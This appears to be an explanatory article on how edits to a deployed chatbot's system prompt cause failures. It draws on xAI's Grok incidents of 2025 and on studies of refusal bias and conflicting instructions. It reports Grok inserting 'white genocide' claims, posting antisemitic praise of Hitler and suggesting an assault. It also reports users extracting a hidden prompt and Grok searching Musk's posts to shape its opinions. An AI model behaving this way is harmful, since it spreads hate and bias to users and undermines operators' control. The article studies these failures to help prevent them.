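# Quick edits to a deployed AI model's instructions: how they go wrong and how to catch them before release

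## What are a deployed model's instructions, and who can change them?

A deployed model is an AI model that the public or a company's customers already use. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Each is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Training determines most of what the model can do, but its behavior in a given product also depends on the system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary prose that the operator places before the user's message each time the model answers. An operator can rewrite these instructions in minutes without changing the model itself.

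*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) measured 407 leaked and reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and found that they contain more directions for doing the job than language about values or refusals. Leaked text can be incomplete, but a comparison with prompts that vendors had published supported the finding. System prompts also supply facts. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a passage, written for Claude, about an export-control dispute that June. The dispute came after the model's training data ended, so the passage was the model's only information about it. A system prompt can also change while the model stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one prompt in October 2025 and a revised one in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*).

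### How one reply comes about

Suppose that an invented airline, Larkfield Air, runs a chatbot on its website with this system prompt:

> You are the customer assistant of Larkfield Air.
> Answer questions about bookings, baggage and refunds.
> Use only the fare rules supplied with the conversation.
> If the rules do not cover a case, say so and offer to connect the customer to a member of staff.
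> Be polite, and keep answers under 120 words.

Real instructions can run to many pages, though the example in OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects*, a guide for developers, is three short sentences. Suppose a customer asks whether Larkfield will refund a ticket for a flight she missed because of a funeral. The harness passes her question to the model. It is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and sets its defaults.

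1. The harness fetches the current system prompt from wherever the company stores it.
2. It adds descriptions of the tools that the model may call on, such as a booking search.
3. It adds retrieved material: here the fare rules and the customer's booking. A coding assistant would get files at this point, and a chatbot on a social network would get posts.
4. It adds the earlier conversation, if there is one, and then the new message.
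5. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens (fragments of text, each represented by a number) and produces an answer token by token. If it produces a request for a tool instead, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again.
6. Filters, which are separate checks on what goes in or comes out, may block or replace the answer before the customer sees it.

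The order differs between products. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's server puts a system message first, then the tool definitions, then the instructions that come with Codex. After these come a note on permissions, any instructions from the user's own files, a description of the working directory and finally the user's message. Each item has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

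Codex also sends the whole conversation again with every request, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next, not even its instructions. A new line in the instructions therefore takes effect with the first request that contains it.

Now somebody in Larkfield's marketing department, tired of complaints about evasive replies, replaces the fourth line of the prompt with "Always give the customer a clear answer." The edit enters at step 1, and every later step runs as before. But the model is now told to always give a clear answer while still being told to answer only from the fare rules. Where those rules don't cover funerals, the model may well invent a refund policy. The new line also applies to every other conversation, including those about wheelchairs and lost suitcases, which the marketer was not thinking of.

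Such slips occur in real projects. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects and confirmed that 15 had introduced an inconsistency. One prompt contained an instruction to write chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and, further down, "Keep it short!" The 15 cases are just over one per cent of the changes, but a language model did the first screening and may have missed some.

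### Five places to change behaviour

The system prompt is one of several places where a company can make a behavioural change, meaning any change meant to alter how a deployed model answers. The slowest method is further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual process, which starts by training the model on a broad set of ideal responses. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers, a set of scoring signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI shipped five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, is quicker. An older developers' guide from Anthropic said it takes hours or even days, and listed high-end processors and labelled data among its requirements.

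In April 2025, OpenAI used both a prompt edit and a model rollback to address a new GPT-4o update that flattered users too readily. Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

| Place of change | Time to take effect | Cost | Reach | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Hours or days for a small job, longer for a major update | Specialised hardware, example data, staff time | Every product that adopts the new version | Restore the old model: about a day for GPT-4o |
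| System prompt | Minutes | Almost nothing | Every conversation that uses the text | Put the old text back |
| Harness code | One software release | Engineers' time | Users of that product, sometimes only under certain conditions | Another software release |
| Default setting | Minutes, or one software release | Little to make, though it can raise or lower running costs | Everyone who has not chosen a value personally | Restore the old value |
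| Filters | Minutes for a simple rule, longer for a trained classifier | Low for a rule; data and training for a classifier | Every message that passes through them | Switch off or restore |

The row on filters is an estimate from general engineering practice. The evidence for three of the other rows comes from a single well-documented product, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is a post-mortem, a written account of what failed, why, and what the company will do differently. It covers three changes that Anthropic made in the spring of 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, and it restored the old default 34 days later, on 7 April. On 26 March it released harness code with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, but only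 in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug 15 days later, on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, which it removed 4 days later, on 20 April. "Easy to reverse" in the table means easy once somebody knows what to reverse, because Anthropic spent nearly all of this time noticing that something was wrong and working out what. That took more than a week for the bug alone.

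The system prompt is the fastest of the five to change, partly because nothing needs retraining. O'Reilly's *Prompt Engineering* describes prompting as a way to guide behaviour without changing the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. The harness also reads one stored text into every conversation, so a single save can reach every user at once unless the company releases the change in steps. A default setting can be just as quick to change, but it only moves the model along a scale that engineers have already built, such as more or less effort, whereas a sentence in the prompt can ask for anything.

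An edit to a system prompt does not always affect every use of the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt for the Claude apps do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. The apps also use more than one version of the prompt. Some chats with web search turned off use the version that Anthropic publishes for its current models, and other chats use unpublished versions.

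### Who holds the pen

Authority over a model's instructions is layered. *Position is Power* (2025) ranks the model's developer first, then the deployer (a business, like Larkfield, that builds a product on somebody else's model), then the user. OpenAI uses a similar chain of command. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. When a model's developer also runs the chatbot, as with ChatGPT and Grok, one company holds the top two layers.

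Nobody outside the top layer sees all of the instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users who write their own standing instructions are still bound by higher ones that they can neither see nor change. Businesses also have only a partial view, because the parties who contribute instructions can't fully see one another's constraints, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026). If Larkfield's chatbot starts to misbehave when Larkfield has changed nothing, its staff may be unable to tell whether the cause is in a higher layer.

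Who can edit a prompt inside a company depends a good deal on the company's tools. Langfuse, which sells software for managing prompts, describes a typical arrangement. The chatbot fetches whichever version of the prompt is labeled "production". A product manager can write a new version without affecting the chatbot. Once the manager or an approver moves the label to that version, the chatbot uses the new text the next time it fetches the prompt, without a programmer or a software release. Langfuse can restrict who moves the label and log every change, but only on certain paid plans, so whether a second person has to approve a change depends on which plan the company has bought and which settings it has turned on.

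This arrangement rests on the idea that a prompt is a setting. Grepture's *How to Separate Prompts from Code with Server-Side Prompt Serving* argues that swapping "friendly" for "professional" should not need a developer, a code review and a release, because prompts are closer to marketing copy or on-off switches than to program logic. Grepture sells a tool for this, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the complaint is fair because the people at an airline who know the refund policy are seldom its programmers.

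OpenAI used to encourage the same habit. Its *Enhanced Prompt Management* introduced prompts as "reusable configuration" that developers could edit and store in a dashboard. TestingCatalog dates the launch to June 2025. A year later, OpenAI changed its approach. *Deprecations* schedules the shutdown of those stored prompts for 30 November 2026, and *Prompting* now advises developers to treat prompts as application code, with review, tests, a version history and a way to undo changes. According to the migration guide, this is because prompt changes should go through the same review and release process as the product's logic.

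In conventional software, a specification states what the program should do, and a reviewer can check the code against it. A prompt is both specification and implementation, as *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) observes, so a reviewer can check it only against the model's actual behaviour. Everyday practice has been less rigorous. Several of the developers interviewed for the paper moved prompts between environments by copying and pasting, and one put off testing small changes until there were enough of them to justify the expense.

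Tafreshipour and colleagues found much the same in the records of open-source projects. Programmers mentioned the prompt change in only 21.9 per cent of the notes attached to their updates, and most of those notes were no more informative than "Tweak prompts". The researchers then tried to re-run prompts from before and after a change in 101 projects, but only seven had the test cases or example inputs needed to do so. The data come from public Python projects and stop in August 2024, so they are evidence of programmers' general habits but weak evidence of how any large chatbot company works.

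### Four kinds of failure

Checking an edit is harder than reading it because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* calls this behaviour non-deterministic. One good reply therefore proves very little, and Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* asks developers to have success criteria and a way to test against them before they start rewording. Discussions of such tests often use four terms. An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks or questions that a company uses to score a model's behaviour. A regression is something the system did well before a change and does worse after it. An A/B test gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results, for instance by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rollback is a return to the previous version.

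Edits go wrong in four main ways, and the remedies differ. The simplest is that someone makes an edit without permission, by breaking a rule or bypassing a technical control. When Grok began to raise "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person responsible had circumvented the existing review. The company did not say how anyone had such access, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted.

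An unreviewed edit is one that its author was allowed to make but that went live without a second person's approval. The Larkfield marketer's edit fits this description if the airline lets marketing staff change the prompt on their own. The Grok edit of February 2025 probably does too, because an xAI co-founder said in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The distinction between unreviewed and unauthorised edits is not always clear, and Engadget counts the Grok edit as unauthorised. The classification depends on whether the company had a rule or a lock for the employee to break, or only a custom of asking.

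A company can review, approve and test an edit but still test it too narrowly. Anthropic's April change to the Claude Code prompt passed several weeks of internal testing, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was a change in training, did well in its evaluations and A/B test.

Old instructions can also come back by accident. Suppose Larkfield added the line "Offer every customer a free rebooking" during a strike, later dropped it, but left the old file on its server. Months later, an engineer releases unrelated harness code that happens to load that file. Nobody has edited the prompt, so a reviewer who checks only prompt edits would miss the change. The documented case is Grok's run of antisemitic posts in July 2025. xAI blamed, among other things, a line of system prompt that Willison could not find in the history of the company's published prompts.

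## What went wrong with the edits to Grok in 2025?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and now also owns the social network X. Any X user can put a question to Grok by writing "@grok" in a post, and the bot answers in a short public post of its own, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, explains. Users can therefore see the effects of a bad change almost at once. They usually can't see the instructions that the bot received, so what anyone knows about the causes depends heavily on what xAI chose to disclose.

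### February: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and within days its staff were making repairs. Users had shared screenshots in which Grok answered that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder in charge of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said that the company had patched it, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

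The next change got xAI into trouble. An employee added an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump, gets briefly censored* (2025), users reported finding it among the directions for search. It would therefore have applied to the web pages and posts that the harness retrieved.

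Users found the line by asking Grok for it. An X user known as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of it, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which somebody asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show the instructions behind its answer. Grok's reply included the line and also called Musk "a notable contender" because of his reach and influence, so the edit did not keep his name out of that conversation. Grok may not have needed a retrieved source to connect him with disinformation.

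A chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, because a model can invent a plausible one. In this case, Babuschkin confirmed the instruction on 23 February. He admitted that the employee had asked nobody, and wrote that this person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that Musk had played no part and that xAI had reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. Euronews checked that the edit had been reversed by asking Grok the question again, and this time it answered "Elon Musk". The employee's motive and Musk's non-involvement rest on Babuschkin's word. In the posts that the press quoted, he did not say when the edit was made, so it is unclear how long it was live.

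Babuschkin also argued that the system was "working as it should" because xAI kept its prompts open to users. That description is generous, since the prompt itself included an order never to display it, as The Decoder pointed out. Babuschkin said the order was meant to keep the text from slipping into ordinary answers. xAI found out about the edit because some users were curious and the model happened to disclose its instructions.

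The February edit was most likely unreviewed rather than unauthorised. But in its May statement, xAI referred to an "existing" review process for prompt changes. If that process existed in February, the employee skipped it, and the edit was also unauthorised.

### May: "white genocide" under unrelated posts

xAI put the time of the next edit at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, 14 May. That day, people who asked Grok about a wrestling match, or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. When a user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok's answer did not mention baseball. It described the genocide claim as "highly debated", cited a group that reports high murder rates among farmers, and added that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined". There is no evidence that South Africa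 has organised killings of white farmers, as Czopek notes. So the edit forced the topic into the conversation, but it did not make this reply a plain endorsement of the claim.

Outsiders established these facts without xAI's help. Engadget reports that CNBC questioned Grok and got the same kind of reply. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day, then published its account late on Thursday.

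According to xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the admission that the existing review "was circumvented". The statement did not include the text of the edit, but a version reported in *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* ends with the words "even if the query is unrelated". If that version is accurate, Grok brought the topic into threads about baseball because the edit instructed it to.

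xAI blamed the same edit for a second embarrassment. In mid-May Grok answered a question about the Holocaust by expressing scepticism about the figure of six million Jewish dead, on the ground that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It's hard to see why an instruction about one political topic would change an answer about another. The edit may have been broader than xAI's description of it, or a narrow instruction may have spilled over, or the edit may simply have been a convenient thing to blame. The text of the edit and the exact times of the reply and the rollback would help to settle this.

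Nobody outside xAI knows who made the edit. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* explains why suspicion fell on Musk. The day before the edit, he had shared a post about roadside crosses, each of which supposedly stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. Gizmodo admits that it has no proof against Musk, and that staff who had watched Grok contradict him could have made the edit to please him. The time of the edit, 3:15 a.m. in California, doesn't settle the question either, because it was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land.

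Grok's own answers about the edit are worthless as evidence. When CNBC asked, it denied that anyone had programmed it to promote the idea. After xAI released its statement, Grok blamed "some rogue employee", an explanation it may well have picked up from the statement or the press coverage. Since the person who made the edit is unknown, so is the motive. The edit could have been made out of political conviction or a wish to please, as a protest meant to embarrass the company, or as an experiment that reached the public by mistake.

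Of the three incidents, this one most clearly involved an unauthorised edit, though only by xAI's account. The word "circumvented" could describe a junior engineer who exploited a gap in the software or an executive who told someone to skip the review. The two cases need different remedies, because a technical lock stops the engineer but may not stop someone with the authority to have it opened. After the July incident, a group of House Democrats asked the Pentagon, which had just bought a version of Grok, whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" it, Jewish Insider reported.

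### July: sixteen hours of antisemitic replies

Musk had been promising for weeks to overhaul Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". Over the same holiday weekend, xAI changed the prompt it had published since May. It added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the update to Sunday, 6 July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen of the AI education non-profit CivAI placed it on Monday.

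A second change followed late on Monday night. xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025) describes an update to "an upstream code path", which means harness code that runs before the model receives its input. By this account, nobody had edited the prompt, but the update unintentionally appended a set of deprecated instructions, which were out of use but still in the code.

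On Tuesday Grok posted antisemitic replies for hours. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg had posted a callous message about children who died in the Texas floods. Grok's reply linked the surname to extremism, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Jewish Insider reported that Grok gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and sexually assaulting him. *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok's Blatant Antisemitic Language on X* (2025), from Senator John Hickenlooper's office, reproduces a later letter in which sixteen senators told Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

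The times of these events matter for what follows, but xAI is the only source for some of those times. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the date of the company's explanation.

| Pacific time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 7 July, about 11 p.m. | The code update goes live | xAI |
| Tue 8 July, 7:53 a.m. | Fortune reports that users see a shift to the right and that xAI has changed the published prompt | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
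| Tue 8 July, morning | xAI's staff notice bad replies and start to investigate | xAI |
| Tue 8 July, about 3 p.m. | Grok's account disowns the posts as an error from "an earlier model iteration" | Czopek |
| Tue 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches the bot off on X | xAI |
| Tue 8 July, about 4 p.m. | The account announces that xAI is removing the posts | Czopek |
| Wed 9 July | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches Grok 4 | Czopek |
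| Fri 11 July, late | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation | Engadget |

xAI did not say how its staff came to notice. The announcement on Grok's account thanked "the millions of users on X" and dated the company's action from "being made aware of the content", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes it. That suggests that users had raised the alarm, as they had in February and May.

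To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to measure what each contributed. It blamed three of the old lines, about giving offence, matching the tone of a post and replying like a human. It then deleted the whole appended set and rewrote the surrounding code. In mid-July xAI also had to adjust the prompt of Grok 4, in part because that model searched the web for its own surname and found the MechaHitler meme that came from the earlier posts, as Willison recorded.

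### Which text caused the July posts?

xAI's lawyers and engineers gave the same explanation. Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to members of Congress in August, which Jewish Insider obtained. She wrote that the old instructions had made the bot mirror extremist posts, and that the fault lay only in the layer connecting Grok to X. Critics looked instead at the prompt that xAI had changed on purpose. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the new update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic" on the day of the posts. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers, and that turning "the dial for politically incorrect" will produce a flood of such posts.

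Both critics spoke before xAI disclosed the appended instructions, so they could judge only the change they could see. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* came out after the disclosure and still called the explanation "a flimsy excuse". It attributed the affair to Musk's wish to build his own politics into the model.

The timing somewhat supports xAI's account. The prompt had permitted Grok to be politically incorrect since Sunday, or Monday on Hansen's dating, and the posts that caused the scandal came on Tuesday, while the code update was live. But the gap is short, and people had already begun to notice a change during it. One user had received a reply saying that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported this in Fortune less than nine hours after the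 code update but doesn't give the time of the reply, so it could have come before or after the update, though Hansen also attributed the shift to the published prompt.

The best outside evidence on that prompt comes from New York Times reporters, who put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API. They roughly recreated older versions of the bot by attaching the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the 16 May version gave no answer, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". The 6 July version answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

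So the published prompt could shift political answers even without any of the appended text. The newspaper's headline result is less relevant to the dispute, because it describes the prompt of 11 July, three days after the posts. By then more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social questions such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The newspaper also asked its survey questions one at a time, with no thread of hostile posts for the model to imitate. Praise for Hitler is far more extreme than a shift on government spending, and the test cannot show that one leads to the other.

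Engadget notes that in some cases Grok produced Nazi references "even without being prompted to do so". This weakens Musk's explanation, that users had manipulated an over-eager bot, more than it weakens xAI's fuller one. According to xAI, the old instructions made Grok match the posts already in a thread, and those posts can be hateful even when the person who tags Grok asks an innocent question. xAI also blamed the instruction about not being afraid to offend, which could have had an effect even without a hateful thread. Refuting xAI's explanation would require unprompted replies from threads with no extremist content, and evidence that the old instructions could not have produced them. This is harder to check because xAI deleted many of the posts.

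It also doesn't help xAI's case much that other products built on Grok behaved normally. The Decoder describes a business version that runs without the political instructions and gave much more neutral answers to the same 41 questions. Customers of that version would have noticed nothing wrong on 8 July, whichever text was at fault. Its neutral answers do support the narrower claim that the instructions mattered and that the model alone was not to blame.

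In July, members of the House asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in Grok's training data and weights. Lim replied that the update had not changed the training or the model. This didn't answer their question, because instructions can only bring out what a model is able to produce. Grok had already been trained partly on posts from X, and the update left that training in place.

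The two explanations could also both be true. On 8 July the bot was presumably running with both the new permission and the old instructions, which encouraged the same kind of reply. If each was harmless alone but harmful with the other, removing either would have stopped the posts. In its ablations, xAI would then have correctly identified the old lines as a cause but missed the permission. The company reported which lines it blamed, but it published no results from the ablations and did not say whether it had also tried removing the permission.

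xAI's later handling of the permission is at most weak evidence about whether it caused the antisemitic posts. xAI removed the wording from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, while Grok 4's prompt contained a similar line, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. If the old instructions were the whole cause, xAI had no need to remove the permission, although a company in a scandal might do so anyway. On 15 July xAI brought back a prompt with the permission. The Decoder's account mentions no new wave of praise for Hitler, which counts a little against the view that the permission was enough to cause one. But by then xAI had announced that it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it, which could have hidden a relapse.

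A more informative experiment would compare four versions: both texts, each one alone, and neither, with each version run many times on the threads that had gone wrong. xAI has the logs to do this. Outsiders could have run a rough version, because xAI published the appended instructions and the prompt was public, but they would have had to guess how the harness combined them. The existing evidence supports the claim that the published prompt affected Grok's political answers. It also makes xAI's account of the old instructions plausible, though no outsider has confirmed it. It cannot show how much each text contributed to the posts of 8 July.

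The classification of the July incident depends on whether the permission contributed. On xAI's account, the incident is a clear case of old instructions returning by accident. If the permission did contribute, there was also a second failure, in an edit that xAI made deliberately and published under its own name. That edit would probably belong with changes that a company approves but tests too narrowly, although xAI has not said who approved it or what tests it ran.

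### The promises of May and the tests of July

xAI had made three promises after the May incident, less than eight weeks before Grok praised Hitler. The company said it would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts on GitHub (a website for storing and sharing code), and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The promise of review applied to employees who modify the prompt, so it did not cover the July update, which modified code. The update's author may not have known that it would alter the prompt. xAI did not say in its July account whether a second person had looked at the code. A reviewer would have had to notice that the code reached a store of old instructions, which is harder than spotting an offensive sentence in a text file.

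xAI did publish its prompts, which is how outsiders learned of the weekend's change so quickly. But the published file did not contain the instructions that the update appended, so for sixteen hours the bot ran on text that the public could not read there.

Monitoring is harder to judge, since xAI has never said when the first bad reply appeared or when a member of the new team saw one. By its own account, staff had noticed the problem by the morning of 8 July but did not switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m., so Grok stayed on for more than three hours after the company knew. xAI said it shut the bot down because of "increased abusive usage". The monitoring team was meant to speed up the response when everything else failed, but the May replies had stopped within a few hours, before the team existed.

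xAI also maintained in July that it follows "standard procedures" of evaluation and testing before it releases changes to the bot. Its description is quite specific. Staff first test a new model by itself. They then connect it to the bot and test the whole system from end to end, including the bot's prompt and tools, against a range of the personas found on X. They also carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Lim made the same point in August when she insisted on "extensive evaluations" before any update.

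Nearly all of this describes what xAI does when it introduces a new model, and the update of 7 July did not introduce one. xAI never said that this update had gone through the tests. The company may have considered it a routine technical change and skipped them. It may have tested the bot in a setting where the old instructions did not load. Or it may have run all the tests on the full instructions and found nothing wrong. That would be the most worrying possibility, because the tests would have missed behaviour that X users provoked within hours.

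The senators' letter of 25 July asked xAI to describe, by 8 August, the checks it had introduced after May, any departure from its normal process in May or July, and any warning signs in the tests. Lim's August letter replied to the House members instead, one of whom, Tom Suozzi, thanked the company for a "thorough response". As Jewish Insider reports it, the letter listed new testing protocols but did not describe the results of the old ones. xAI's July account describes one of the new tests. After deleting the old instructions, staff simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the problem and checked the bot's replies.

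## Why can one sentence change answers to unrelated questions?

The harness sends the whole system prompt with every request, and the model computes each token of its reply from all the text before it, with no separate step that first picks out the relevant instructions. When a Larkfield customer asks about a lost suitcase, the input also includes the line about refunds. Training usually leads the model to give such a line little weight but doesn't guarantee it, so nobody can tell just by reading a line which answers it will affect.

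Sometimes the instruction explicitly covers unrelated queries, as the reported text of the "white genocide" edit did. It is harder to explain why a line that mentions one subject, or none, changes answers on other subjects.

### Lines that shift a general tendency

One reason is that many lines adjust a general tendency of the model, such as its readiness to refuse, which then affects its answer to every question. The best measurements of this effect concern refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote eight kinds of system prompt, some favouring direct answers and others favouring refusal. Each kind had three degrees of precision, from a vague appeal to safety to an explicit rule with a default for doubtful cases. They sent the same requests to 13 models under the different prompts. Some requests were harmful,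 while others only sounded harmful, like a Larkfield passenger's question about how to pack kitchen knives in a checked suitcase.

A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. To separate the two, the researchers used signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to experiments on perception. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

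d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate harmful requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The average c fell from 0.553 under the prompts that favoured answering to 0.302 under those that favoured refusing, and c fell in all 13 models. The differences in d′ were smaller and varied in direction from model to model. By these formulas, a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is close to the averages in the study, would refuse 82 per cent of harmful requests instead of 74 per cent, and nearly 7 per cent of safe requests instead of 4 per cent. A line against helping with harm would therefore make the model refuse a few more passengers' questions about their knives. Making the prompts more precise also led to more refusals and did not reliably help the models tell harmful requests from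 safe ones.

The result is solid for the ten open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), which each answered 850 requests under each prompt. It is tentative for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because cost limited the researchers to 28 to 30 requests for each.

Even a line with no connection to the task can affect the answer. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts about tone, persona or ritual, and rejected any that contained words related to the task. They tested 24 of these prompts on a second model, kept the five that gave the highest accuracy, generated variations of those, and repeated the process. On Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models they tested, the final prompts averaged 73 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 60 per cent for a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step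 reasoning. Using the same kind of search, they also found prompts that made models favour the first option in multiple-choice questions or even numbers in arithmetic, often more strongly than a direct instruction did.

These researchers looked for extreme cases, so the result shows what an irrelevant line can do but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary one does it. Some of the gain may also be superficial, because the winning prompts may have helped mainly by getting answers into the form that the scoring software expected. Under the standard prompts, the same model solved only 47 to 83 per cent of a set of grade-school word problems, which is suspiciously low for its size. Even if formatting explains the gain, the effect matters to an operator, since a sentence that changes the form of an answer can break a product.

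The New York Times tested Grok's successive prompts. According to The Decoder, Grok answered on 8 July 2025 that there are "potentially infinite" genders, but on 11 July it called the idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two. In between, xAI had added instructions to act more independently and not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and The Decoder mentions no new instruction about gender. The newspaper compared whole prompts, though, so the change can't be traced to any one sentence. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a more controlled experiment, which gave Grok 4's published prompt a conservative Christian slant while keeping its structure and tone. The paper's method for detecting ideological shifts, which had worked on short artificial prompts, appeared to work here too, so the length of a real prompt apparently does not hide such a change.

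A model can also act on something it infers from its input, even when no line of the prompt asks it to. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 was searching X for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the log included a search restricted to Musk's account. Nothing in the published prompt called for this. The model did not search for Musk's posts when asked about mangoes, and The Decoder reports that asking "Who should one" support instead of "Who do you" support produced a longer answer with a range of sources. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that it was xAI's product, and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The searches are well documented, but this explanation is plausible rather than certain,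 because a model's written reasoning does not always accurately record how it reached an answer.

### When two instructions conflict

A new line can also change an answer when it conflicts with an old one and the model follows the new line instead. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 tasks with instructions that no single reply could satisfy together. In one, the first line calls for data field names in camelCase and the second calls for snake_case. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied only how it reached the model, such as its position, the role of the message that carried it, the label naming its source, or a stated priority. They collected 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models and used ordinary code to check which line each reply had followed.

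When both lines were in one message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. Within the system message, models followed the second line only 11 to 36 per cent of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, the first lost much of its advantage, and in most tests models followed the later message more often.

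The marketer at Larkfield put "Always give the customer a clear answer" directly below the rule to use only the supplied fare rules. If Larkfield's model behaved like the ones in the study, it would usually follow the older rule when the two clashed, but it would invent refund policies in a tenth to a third of those conversations. Somebody who tried the new prompt twice could easily conclude that it was safe. If the marketer had put her sentence at the top instead, the odds would be roughly reversed, and the model would usually follow her sentence rather than the fare rule.

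The customer would get no warning in either case. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for words that signal a conflict or a hedge, and found them in at most 2.92 per cent. Staff reading the transcripts would see a confident answer and no sign that the model had to choose.

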